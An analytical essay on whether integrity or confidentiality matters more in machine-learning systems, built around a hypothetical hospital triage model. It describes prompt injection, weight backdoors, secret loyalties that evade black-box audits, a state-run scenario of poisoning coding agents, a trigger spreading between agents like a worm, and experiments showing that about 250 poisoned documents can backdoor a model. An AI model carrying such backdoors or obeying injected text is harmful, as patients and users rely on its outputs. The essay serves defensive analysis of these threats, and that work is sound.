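# Integrity versus confidentiality in machine-learning systems: training data, model weights and user queries

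## What confidentiality and integrity mean in a machine-learning system

Computer security tries to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are known together as the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that information reaches only authorized people and programs. Integrity, at its narrowest, means that nobody alters data, programs or processes without authority. Availability means that a system works when people need it. The triad is older than modern machine learning, in which engineers build software by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules, but it still applies fairly well. Some security researchers now argue that integrity matters more than confidentiality in machine-learning systems, because people and other software act on a model's outputs. Much of that argument depends on what "integrity" covers, and security writers do not all define it the same way.

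Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) illustrates confidentiality, integrity and availability with a payroll example. Confidentiality fails if an employee finds out the boss's salary, integrity fails if an employee changes his own salary, and availability fails if the paychecks come out late. In a military command system, the same failures are an enemy learning a missile's target coordinates, an enemy altering them, and the missile not launching when ordered.

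### A triage assistant from end to end

A hypothetical hospital wants software to help its nurses decide which emergency patients to see first. It collects records of past visits, each with the nurse's note on arrival, the urgency rating and the patient's outcome. It then uses these records to adapt a language model that a software company has already built from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web.

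Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe how such a model is trained. Training takes a body of text, the corpus, and produces a first model. Fine-tuning takes that model and a set of labelled examples and produces an updated model. The hospital's records are used at this stage. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the model again using outputs ranked from better to worse. At every stage, the training software compares the model's output with what the data call for and slightly changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference. There may be billions of weights, and nobody can identify a single one that makes the model treat chest pain as urgent, because the behaviour comes from all of them together. However, the hospital's computers store the weights as a file, which anyone with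 access can copy or overwrite.

Once the model is in use, a nurse sends it a query describing the patient at the desk. The software adds context, which may include the developer's standing instructions, documents from a database and the output of other programs. The model uses all of this to compute a probability for every token (a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

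In an agent, software carries out the model's output as commands. Villa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of unread emails. The model first writes a short program that fetches the messages, passes their text back to the model and sends the resulting summary to the user. A hospital agent might read laboratory results, order a blood test or move a patient up the queue without a nurse checking the output first.

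Every asset along this route can fail through disclosure or through corruption.

| Asset | Disclosure failure | Integrity failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | An outsider obtains the visit records with the names still in them | Someone adds invented visits in which chest pain proved harmless (data poisoning) |
| Weights | A contractor copies the file and sells it | An intruder edits the file so that the model underrates one group of patients |
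| Queries | A stranger reads the log of what nurses typed about their patients | A referral letter in the query contains a hidden line telling the model to answer "urgent" (prompt injection) |
| Answers | A patient's rating appears on a screen in the waiting room | A program between the model and the nurse's screen swaps two patients' ratings |
| An agent's actions | The agent emails test results to the wrong clinic | The agent orders a drug on the strength of a forged laboratory result |

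### The narrow and the broad sense of integrity

All the integrity failures in the table involve interference. In *The Age of Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this the narrow sense of integrity. His examples are a changed bank balance, a deletion from a criminal record, and a murder committed by deleting an allergy from a medical file. More broadly, he writes, integrity means that data is accurate from collection through every later use until deletion, and both attacks and honest mistakes count as failures.

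He supports the broad sense with an analogy. A website that leaves personal data exposed has suffered a privacy breach even if no one looked at the data. Likewise, a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has suffered an integrity breach even if no one manipulated anything. The analogy works for missing safeguards, since a hospital where any member of staff could have rewritten the triage records unnoticed has a problem whether or not anyone did. The analogy works less well for plain error, because the website lacked a safeguard, whereas a hospital may check its records with great care and still hold some false ones.

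Clive Robinson, commenting on the essay, objected that integrity means that data passes from one point to another without meaningful change. On that view, garbage data that arrives unchanged still has integrity, and Schneier is describing truth.

The objection is an old one. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report that the research organisation MITRE prepared for the US Air Force, starts from the everyday idea of a person of integrity, someone who behaves consistently by some standard, whether the standard is good or bad. Similarly, a part of a computer system has integrity if one can trust it to adhere to a well-defined code of behaviour. Biba assumed that some outside authority had already established that the system behaved properly, so the integrity problem was to stop anyone from corrupting it afterwards. He left errors already inside a program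 to program verification.

That assumption is hard to make for a trained model. No authority has verified the triage assistant in Biba's sense, and it is not clear how one could, since Villa and colleagues hold that neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition in systems built for many purposes. Integrity in the narrow sense can therefore protect a model's behaviour from change without anyone knowing whether that behaviour was right to begin with. This is probably the best reason to want integrity in the broad sense as well.

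Villa and colleagues offer a way to keep the two apart in numbers. They posit a test, φ, which marks each combination of prompt, context and result as acceptable or not. A system is *p*-complete if, with no attacker interfering, its results pass the test with probability at least *p*. Next they let an attacker in, with some stated set of powers: to see the model after a round of training, to insert data into a round of training, to insert text when the model is in use, or only to send queries. The attacker wins by bringing about a result that fails the test, and the attacker's advantage is

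advantage = Pr(attacker wins) − (1 − *p*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the triage assistant rates 95 patients in 100 acceptably without interference, but that an attacker who can insert text into referral letters gets a bad rating 40 times in 100. The attacker's advantage is the increase in the rate of bad ratings, 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. The remaining 0.05 is ordinary error, which is a failure of integrity only in the broad sense. Villa and colleagues distinguish safety from security in the same way, treating a problem as one of safety if no attacker has corrupted any step of the pipeline.

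The test also covers confidentiality, since φ can reject an answer that reveals private data. But it applies only to the model's output. Copying the weights doesn't count as a win in this game, because an attacker may have access to the model from the start.

### Neighbouring ideas, case by case

Accuracy, robustness, authenticity and privacy all overlap with the two properties, and particular cases pull them apart.

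A record can be false even if nobody has altered it. If a clerk types "no known allergies" for a patient who is allergic to penicillin, and nobody changes the entry for ten years, the record has integrity in the narrow sense but not in the broad sense, because it was inaccurate from the start. A cryptographic signature, a code that lets anyone check who issued a file and that it has not changed since, would still be valid if the hospital had attached one to the record. A companion essay, Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, similarly says that encrypting corrupted data "just locks in errors".

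An authorised edit can also do harm. In 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that, by the essay's count, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike was authorised to send it, so narrow integrity held, but correct processing failed. Narrow integrity did fail in the SolarWinds attack of 2020, when Russian hackers got into the company's software packaging process and added malicious code, which went to 18,000 customers and stayed hidden for 14 months. In both cases the update came from the supplier whose name was on it, so customers could not use authenticity, the property of coming from the stated source, to judge whether the contents were sound.

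Authorization is especially hard to apply to training data. Someone who posts false medical advice on his own website has altered nothing without permission. If a developer later adds that page to a training corpus, it is unclear whether integrity in the narrow sense has failed and, if so, when.

The reverse of the false-record case is a tampered model that gives correct answers. Suppose an intruder edits the triage assistant's weights so that it rates a patient as urgent whenever a certain phrase appears in the notes, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. The answers for every patient without the phrase are as good as before, and a test on last year's cases would find nothing wrong. The attacker has not yet won the game defined by Villa and colleagues, because every result so far has passed. Under Biba's standard, the breach happened when the intruder changed the weights. The game is useful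 for measuring harm done, while Biba's standard helps the hospital judge whether its earlier tests still apply to the model it is running.

Robustness means that a system keeps performing well when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Schneier counts fooling a self-driving car with small stickers on a road sign as an integrity violation, although nobody tampers with the car's software and the camera records the sign accurately. Robinson argues in his comments that guarantees about a physical object stop at the sensor, where separate guarantees about data begin. Whether the stickers break integrity or only expose poor robustness depends on whether one counts the sign as part of the system. The same question arises when a patient exaggerates his pain to a nurse who types exactly what he says.

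Privacy, finally, concerns whether the use of information about people respects their reasonable expectations, and confidentiality is only part of it. If the hospital authorises its marketing staff to mine triage notes for insurance sales, confidentiality holds by the hospital's own rules because only authorised people have seen the notes, but the patients would still have a complaint. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* gives a similar example, a smart speaker that turns family conversation into advertising profiles. It treats this as a matter of "contextual integrity", which it lists alongside the integrity of input, processing and storage.

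The essay uses "integrity" very broadly. Its list of integrity failures includes the CrowdStrike crash, whose visible effect was a loss of availability, and a 2023 bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversation histories, which most readers would call a leak. The second entry is partly defensible, since the affected users also had chats in their accounts that were not theirs and no way to prove it. But the more of confidentiality and availability the word covers, the easier it is to argue that integrity matters most, and the less useful that claim is for deciding where to spend money.

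### Rules for secrets and rules for trust

In the 1970s researchers working for the US military turned both properties into exact rules about who may read and write what. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the work for confidentiality. In their model every file has a classification, such as secret or unclassified, and every user has a clearance. Programs act on users' behalf and each runs at some current level, which may be lower than the user's clearance. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates the two rules in modern notation:

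- No reading up: a user may observe a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification.
- No writing down: an untrusted program may alter a file only if the file's classification is at least as high as the program's current level.

The ban on reading up needs little defence. The ban on writing down guards against malicious software, which can leak data even when the user is honest. In Sandhu's example, Dick may read a private file and would never betray it, but he uses a text editor from Harry, who has programmed it to copy whatever Dick opens into a new file that Harry can read. If Dick is working at the secret level and Harry has no clearance, the rules require the copy to be secret too, so Harry cannot open it.

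The rules allow a program at the unclassified level to write to a secret file, which could damage it. Sandhu calls this a curious aspect of the ban on writing down. Some versions of the model prevent this by letting programs write only at their own level.

Biba's answer was a separate set of levels for integrity, which the hospital or the Air Force would assign by the damage that sabotage of a file could do. His example was a database of transport routes, which many harmless programs need to read but on which military logistics depend in an emergency. No single label can make such a file open to every reader and closed to nearly every writer. With separate labels, his strict policy mirrors the rules for secrecy:

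- No reading down: a program may observe a file only if the file's integrity level is at least as high as the program's.
- No writing up: a program may alter a file only if the program's integrity level is at least as high as the file's.

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* contains a short proof that these rules are enough to stop contamination. The proof considers a chain of files in which each program reads one file and writes the next. The ban on reading down means each program is no more trusted than the file it reads, and the ban on writing up means the file it writes is no more trusted than the program. Each file is therefore no more trusted than the one before it, so the last is no more trusted than the first. The proof depends on the trust levels being assigned correctly.

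Biba also considered gentler policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level *i* sinks to that of the least trusted file it has read:

*i*(program, after reading) = min(*i*(program, before), *i*(file)).

The program's integrity level never rises again. Biba disliked this because a program could lose access to files it needed to write, and only restarting it would restore that access. His ring policy lets a program read anything without lowering its level and leaves the program to check what it reads.

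A system can apply both sets of rules at once. Write *c* for the level of confidentiality and *i* for the level of integrity. Then, as Sandhu sets out, a program may

- read a file only if *c*(program) ≥ *c*(file) and *i*(program) ≤ *i*(file);
- write a file only if *c*(program) ≤ *c*(file) and *i*(program) ≥ *i*(file).

The possible labels then form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label above both. Information may flow only upward, from public, highly trusted files at the bottom toward secret, untrusted files at the top.

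The hospital's model ends up with the most restrictive label, secret and untrusted. Its patient records are secret and, we assume, trusted, while the web text is public and untrusted. A training program that reads the records must run at the secret level, and one that reads the web text must run at the untrusted level, so a program that reads both must be secret and untrusted. It may write only to files with that same label, so the weights carry it too. So must any program that reads the weights to answer a query, and so must the answer. The low-water mark policy gives the same result, because the program's integrity level drops when it reads the first web page and fine-tuning on trusted records afterwards does not raise it. Restarting the program would mean training the model again from the beginning.

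Taken literally, the label makes the assistant close to useless. It could not enter its ratings in the patient's chart, which is a trusted file, or show them to anyone without clearance for the records behind the model. An agent would break the ban on writing up every time it ordered a blood test. The label describes the worst case because, as Sandhu explains, anyone who doesn't know what a program does must assume that information flows wherever it could. A given answer may be sound and contain no trace of any patient, but under the rules nobody can infer this from where the answer came from.

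Practical systems have always needed exceptions to these rules. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), a refinement of the original model, exempts a trusted program from the ban on writing down, but only after someone has shown that it will not cause the leaks the ban exists to prevent. Lipner's design for ordinary data processing, which Sandhu describes, also lets system-control programs write down. Later work tried to fit the rules to business better, including Clark and Wilson's commercial policy and *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* (Karger, Austel and Toll, 2000).

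For the triage assistant, the natural exception is a nurse, who reads the rating, looks at the patient and enters her own judgement in the chart. Villa and colleagues propose an automatic version, in which one model suggests a result and another accepts or rejects it. They sketch a proof that the pair is secure if each part is secure. But the checking model may have to be about as complex as the one it checks, which would make the demonstration Bell asked for much harder to provide.

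The two sets of rules are mirror images except in one respect. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, notes that a program must read a secret to leak it but can introduce bad information without reading any. If the hospital keeps a patient's record out of training and out of every query, the model has no copy to leak. Keeping untrusted text out does not similarly ensure correct answers, since a model trained only on verified records can still rate a heart attack as indigestion.

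## The argument that integrity should come first

Most of the early rules for secrecy and trust came from work for the US military. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson argued that businesses needed different rules. Armies and companies both have secrets and need correct records, but in Clark and Wilson's view an army would go furthest to stop an enemy from reading its plans, while a company would go furthest to prevent fraud and error, such as a clerk paying a false invoice or a stock record that no longer matches the warehouse.

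Biba had wanted to keep untrusted programs and people away from trusted files. Clark and Wilson also considered the threat from authorised users, since the typical fraudster is an employee whose job includes updating the accounts. A commercial system therefore has to stop even these users from altering records in ways that lose or corrupt the company's assets. Clark and Wilson borrowed two mechanisms for this from accounting.

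The well-formed transaction lets users change data only through programs that keep the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, when a clerk pays a supplier $500, the program subtracts $500 from both the cash account and the amount the company owes. A clerk who could edit the cash balance directly might pocket the difference, but using the program leaves two matching entries and a line in a log.

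Separation of duty splits an operation among several people. To buy a machine, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth approves the payment. If one person did all four jobs, she could pay her brother's firm for a machine that never arrived, and the books would still balance, because well-formed transactions only keep records consistent with one another. Splitting the jobs keeps the records consistent with what actually happened. Two employees who conspire can get around the split, so Clark and Wilson suggested assigning people to tasks at random, which makes a conspiracy hard to plan.

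In the formal version, the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which files. Someone must first certify each program by showing that it always leaves valid records valid, and that person may not run the program. A certified program must either convert data from outside, such as what a clerk types, into valid data or reject it.

About half of this applies to the hospital's triage assistant. The program that enters ratings in patients' charts can check that the patient exists, that the rating is between 1 and 5 and that the log names the model version. It can't check that the rating is right, so the hospital still needs the nurse. The model itself can't be a certified program because it lacks the prior verification that Biba's rules also depend on.

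### From bookkeeping to AI

In *The Age of Integrity*, Bruce Schneier argues that integrity is the biggest security problem for anyone building an AI system. He writes that most attacks on these systems are integrity attacks, which he defines to include any manipulation of the training data, the model, the input, the output or the feedback from which the model learns. But the number of attacks is a weak guide to the damage they do, and Schneier classifies attacks by method. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent forward the user's tax returns to a stranger, he would count it as an integrity attack even though the harm to the user is a loss of confidentiality.

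Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer place the argument in the history of the web in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025). In the 1990s, availability came first because organisations were racing to publish. Today's web runs on personal data, and confidentiality comes first. They expect integrity to matter most in a future web where AI agents and machines deal directly with one another. They also say that the importance of all three properties varies with context, so their claim is limited to that future web.

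Schneier and Ottenheimer both have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Inrupt's promotional article *Data Integrity* (2025) introduces Schneier as the company's Chief of Security Architecture and Ottenheimer as its VP of Trust and Digital Ethics. Inrupt sells personal data storage built on Solid, a protocol that gives people control over their own data stores, and the two recommend Solid as one of the remedies. *Why Consumer AI Needs a Data Integrity Foundation* (Inrupt, 2026) quotes Schneier saying that nobody has properly solved integrity, then offers Inrupt's products. This interest doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, but it is a reason to be more careful about the remedy, since a well-kept data store would do nothing about a backdoor in the model that reads it.

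In *AI Integrity*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and addressed to the US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that integrity should come first because it has been neglected. Companies already pay for availability, they say, because outages cost them revenue. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report with a threat model and a defensive framework. They find no equivalent for integrity, where nobody has mapped the threats, defined levels of security or written concrete guidance.

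Their opening scenario takes place in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives steal the credentials of engineers at a leading AI company, work out what its data filters miss and flood public code repositories with material that gets through. The company's next coding agent learns from this material to add subtle security flaws to codebases it recognises as American, rarely enough that the flaws look like ordinary bugs. Researchers at the company find out nine months later. By then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, and government and industry have to rewrite years of software.

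### A claim that could be true by definition

In the broad sense of integrity, every wrong answer is an integrity failure. Putting integrity first then means that a system should above all do its job properly, which hardly anyone would dispute.

Schneier and Ottenheimer sometimes come close to this. They call integrity paramount in four areas. The first is precise control over who can access and modify what information, but controlling access is largely a matter of confidentiality. Their evidence also depends on the broad sense of integrity. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* ends with ten examples of integrity failure, at least six of which involved no attacker. Every loss the essay puts a dollar figure on resulted from a mistake. The Ariane 5 rocket, worth $370 million, destroyed itself in 1996 after a number overflowed. NASA lost the $328 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999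 because two programs used different units. The North American blackout of 2003, which came after a control-room process failed to refresh, cost more than $6 billion. Wrong data can evidently be ruinous, but guarding against tampering would have prevented none of these losses.

Banerjee and Aarne mostly avoid the problem by defining integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. In that narrower sense the claim that integrity should come first could turn out to be false, which makes it worth testing. It rests on four premises:

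1. A model's value lies in the decisions that people and software make on its outputs.
2. Corruption is harder to notice than theft, and it spreads through later decisions.
3. One corrupted model harms everyone who relies on it.
4. Integrity receives too little investment.

### Value in decisions

A hospital buys a triage assistant for the ratings it produces, and most workplace models are also used for their outputs. Banerjee and Aarne cite Ernst & Young's figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. They also note that the creator of Claude Code, a coding agent, reported that AI wrote all of his code contributions in December 2025. When people rely on a model this much, bad outputs lead to bad memos, programs and medical orders, and an agent may act on its output before anyone has read it.

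But heavier use also means that AI systems handle more confidential data. Inrupt itself points out that AI assistants need more intimate data than email providers, social networks or cloud storage did. A hospital that can't keep its patients' notes private may not be able to give them to a model at all, and then the model would make no decisions whose integrity needed protecting. Keeping the weights secret can be valuable too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

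One argument for putting integrity first is that a model still works after a leak. If a thief copies a hospital's logs, the hospital still gets sound ratings from its model, whereas a tampered model might give advice that kills someone. This seems right, but it shows only that a model is of little use without integrity, not that a leak does less harm. If an employer learns about a job applicant's psychiatric history from the logs, the applicant is harmed even if the model's ratings are sound.

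### Detection, spread and repair

Schneier and Ottenheimer warn that AI systems working on manipulated data can produce subtly flawed outputs that look valid, and that these errors can spread through connected systems. According to an essay that Schneier on Security files under "integrity", a compromise can also persist in an AI agent's conversation history and stored responses, and then affect later interactions and other agents. The hardest cases to notice may be secret loyalties, which are undisclosed dispositions to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted such loyalties in test models, and auditors who could only question the models mostly missed them.

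Theft can be even harder to notice than corruption, because copying a file leaves the original in place and working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which could mean that nobody had succeeded, that nobody had noticed or that the victims had not disclosed it. Corruption has to change a model's behaviour at some point to be useful to the attacker, so it at least leaves something to detect.

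Banerjee concedes much of this in a shorter post on the same subject. Attacks that make a model less capable tend to show up on benchmarks, and comparing the weights with saved copies reveals crude edits. He thinks testing might well have caught the backdoor in the 2028 scenario before release, because it activates in all American codebases. He also says that a developer that knew its stored training data was intact could search for hidden triggers by running all of that data through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. But this would take a lot of computing power, and he isn't sure that companies would do it. The premise therefore holds for some corruption, especially a backdoor with a rare trigger, but not for much of the rest.

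A better objection is that nobody can undo a disclosure, whereas a corrupted system can sometimes be restored. In his comments on *The Age of Integrity*, Clive Robinson makes this point by comparing integrity to a tap and data to the water running through it. A plumber can mend the tap, but little can be done about water that has already escaped. Similarly, a hospital can reload a clean copy of its model in an afternoon, but it can't make a leaked diagnosis private again. Nor can a developer recall leaked weights, and whoever holds the copy can remove the model's safeguards.

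Supporters of this argument reply that restoring the model does not undo what people did on its advice. If the assistant sent home a patient who was having a heart attack, restoring a clean copy comes too late to help that patient. Restoration also requires a copy known to be clean and some idea of when the corruption began. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the poisoned agent has already written nearly all the new code, so replacing the agent would not remove the flaws in that code. Schneier himself lists recovery from an integrity breach among the questions that still need research.

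Some leaked information becomes useless over time. A bank can replace a leaked card number within days, but a leaked genome stays accurate for life. So whether the damage is permanent seems to depend less on whether integrity or confidentiality failed than on whether someone has already used the bad answer or the leaked fact in a way that nobody can reverse.

### One model, many users

In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, Chinese intelligence has spent years breaking into codebases one at a time. Once a handful of coding agents write most of the code, a successful attack on one of them can reach software across the whole economy.

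Banerjee raises an objection to his own scenario, which is that a backdoor with wide reach is easier to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coding agent handles 10 million sessions a day and that its developer runs 1,000 realistic test sessions before release. A backdoor that activates in 1 session in 100 would affect 100,000 sessions a day, but the chance that it never activates during the tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A backdoor that activates in 1 session in a million would have a 999 in 1,000 chance of never activating during the tests, but it would affect only ten sessions a day. These figures slightly understate the attacker's chance of avoiding detection, because a tester who triggers the backdoor must still recognise the flaw it produces.

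Ten sessions may be enough if the attacker can choose them. Banerjee suggests that operatives could plant an obscure trigger phrase in codebases they have already penetrated. That would be a serious espionage tool, but it wouldn't harm everyone who relies on the model. He also imagines an economy of agents built on the same model, where agents pass the trigger phrase to one another in ordinary messages and the backdoor spreads like a worm. He presents this as a quick thought he hasn't fully tested.

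In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), a later post, Banerjee argues that buyers can also protect themselves by using several suppliers. A secret loyalty exists only where an attacker has planted it, and one attacker is unlikely to get into every leading AI company. A government could therefore give the same problem to models from three companies and have them check one another's work. The defence fails if one attacker gets into all of them, or if one company pulls so far ahead that no other model can check its product. Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead, so he doesn't consider cross-checking a complete answer.

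Concentration also makes leaks worse. A single provider may hold millions of people's queries, and one break-in could expose a large share of them. Concentration is a good reason to worry about relying on a few large models, but only a limited reason to put integrity ahead of confidentiality.

### Neglect and the next dollar

The claim that integrity is neglected has some support outside IAPS. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls secret loyalties a distinct and neglected threat. RAND, meanwhile, has extended its framework for weights to cover "algorithmic insights", the technical know-how behind a model, which is also a confidentiality concern.

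Integrity isn't entirely neglected. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress for a national security programme, aims to protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. A company may also be right to spend more on secrecy than on integrity if few attackers stand to gain from corrupting a model. Banerjee and Aarne themselves judge that criminals have little financial reason to corrupt models, because stealing weights or data and holding systems to ransom pay better for less effort. They mention one possible exception, an attacker who biases the models that investment funds consult and buys the favoured shares beforehand, but they doubt it would be worth the trouble.

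The argument that companies neglect integrity is probably stronger when the attacker is a state, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely kind of attacker. A company has little reason to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service when much of the damage would fall on other people. Customers can also notice an outage within minutes but may never learn that a model was tampered with, so they are unlikely to reward a company for preventing tampering.

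Even where integrity really is neglected, that is only a reason to spend the next dollar on it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company expects to lose $50 million a year through disclosure and $20 million through corruption. Another $1 million would prevent $3 million of losses if spent on integrity, but only $500,000 if spent on confidentiality, because the company has already taken the cheap precautions there. The company should spend the money on integrity, even though disclosure costs it more than twice as much as corruption.

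Banerjee and Aarne can accept all of this. They recommend government exercises in which experts attack AI companies' systems, voluntary standards, a centre for sharing information about threats, and new research programmes. To justify these, they need only show that extra effort on integrity would do more good than extra effort elsewhere. They don't ask for integrity to rank above confidentiality, and they want the new protections built into the same standards as protections against theft. Their position is therefore easier to defend than Schneier's, but they can't settle which property matters more without comparing losses.

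### A leak and a corrupted model in dollars

Every figure in this comparison is invented. A company leaks 100,000 customer records, and each costs it $150 in notices, compensation and lost business. The leak costs $15 million, once. Another company uses a model that makes 2,000 decisions a day. An attacker has altered 1% of them, or 20 a day, and each does $5,000 of damage, so the corruption costs $100,000 a day. It costs more than the leak once it has lasted longer than

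days = (records × cost per record) ÷ (decisions per day × share altered × damage per altered decision)

which here is $15,000,000 ÷ $100,000 = 150 days.

The ranking therefore depends on when the company notices the corruption, even if the attack is the same. If it finds the corruption after 30 days, it has lost $3 million, a fifth of what the leak cost. If it takes nine months, as in the 2028 scenario, it has lost about $27 million.

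The other figures move the break-even point a long way in either direction.

| What changes | Cost of the leak | Cost of corruption per day | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $15 million | $100,000 | 150 days |
| The model makes 20,000 decisions a day | $15 million | $1 million | 15 days |
| The attacker alters 0.1% of decisions | $15 million | $10,000 | 1,500 days |
| Each altered decision costs $50 | $15 million | $1,000 | 15,000 days |
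| The leak exposes 10 million records | $1.5 billion | $100,000 | 15,000 days |

A break-even point of 15,000 days is about 41 years, so in the last two rows the leak is worse for any practical purpose. The comparison also assumes that the thief takes the records and leaves. If he keeps his access and copies 1,000 new records a day, the leak costs a further $150,000 a day, and the total cost of the corruption never reaches that of the leak.

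The two events may not be equally likely either. If a company has a 10% chance of such a leak in a given year and a 1% chance of such tampering, the expected cost is $1.5 million for the leak and $1,000 for each day the tampering would go unnoticed. The point at which the two expected costs are equal moves from 150 days to 1,500, or just over four years.

A company can also shorten the time to detection. Suppose that a reviewer picks one of the day's decisions at random and examines it closely enough to recognise any tampering. With 1% of decisions altered, she will need 100 days on average to find one, by which time the company has lost $10 million. An attacker who alters only 0.1% of decisions will last ten times as long, 1,000 days on average, but does a tenth of the damage each day, so the expected loss is again $10 million. The share of altered decisions cancels out:

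expected loss = (decisions per day × damage per altered decision) ÷ checks per day.

On these figures, five random checks a week are enough to keep the expected loss below the cost of the leak. But the result depends heavily on how often the reviewer recognises an altered decision. If she recognises only one in ten, the expected loss at one check a day rises to $100 million, and the company needs about seven checks a day to bring it below $15 million.

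## Corrupted training data

An attacker can change a model's behaviour without breaking into the developer's computers. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can post, so an attacker can plant documents there. This attack, called data poisoning, also works on private datasets if the attacker can reach them, for example through a contractor who writes training examples.

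Some effects of poisoning are much easier to notice than others. If somebody adds many crude false records to the visit data behind the hospital's triage assistant, the assistant gets worse at everything, and the hospital sees lower scores on last year's cases. If the false records all understate chest pain in women, the assistant acquires a systematic bias, which an audit would find only if somebody thought to compare men's and women's ratings. A backdoor is even harder to find, because the hospital doesn't know which phrase triggers it. Banerjee and Aarne rank political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model because standard evaluations would probably reveal it.

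### Why a rare trigger is easy to teach

Contradictory training documents push the weights in different directions. If 100,000 documents describe chest pain as an emergency and an attacker adds 250 that describe it as harmless, only about 0.25% of the relevant documents contain the false claim, and the model will rarely repeat it.

A trigger removes the competition. Suppose the attacker's 250 documents call chest pain harmless only after a string of nonsense words that appears nowhere else. Among documents that contain the trigger,

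share supporting the attacker = 250 ÷ (250 + clean documents with the trigger) = 250 ÷ (250 + 0) = 100%.

The developer could add a billion clean documents without lowering this share, because none of them contains the nonsense words that trigger the backdoor. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger either.

This calculation is a simplification because the same weights handle triggered and ordinary text, so clean training can still wear away a backdoor indirectly. The calculation also doesn't show how many documents it takes to install a backdoor, which researchers have had to find out by experiment.

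### How many documents it takes

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so the attacker has to plant more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on pretraining, the first stage of training, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

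Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random. These documents trained the models to write gibberish after a certain trigger, which is a harmless backdoor. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning.

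The researchers measured perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for models of every size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

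The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the smallest and largest models, the poisoned share of the training data was

- 600 million weights: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%;
- 13 billion weights: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%.

The share fell by a factor of about 22, but the attack worked about equally well. The last two columns of the table show how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had depended on a fixed percentage.

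| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at 0.0035% | Documents needed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 | 155,000 |

The larger models had more weights than the smaller ones and were also trained on more clean text, which makes their effects hard to separate. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. They repeated every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

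Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, whose trigger made the model switch from English to German. They trained it into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, by resuming the model's training from a halfway point. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again rose with the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned model's accuracy differed from the original's by no more than one percentage point. Poisoned examples were each less effective when many were packed into the same training step. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

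The pattern also held in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The curve they fitted to the results was

success rate = 0.86 ÷ *n*ᵏ, with *k* = 0.86ᵇ,

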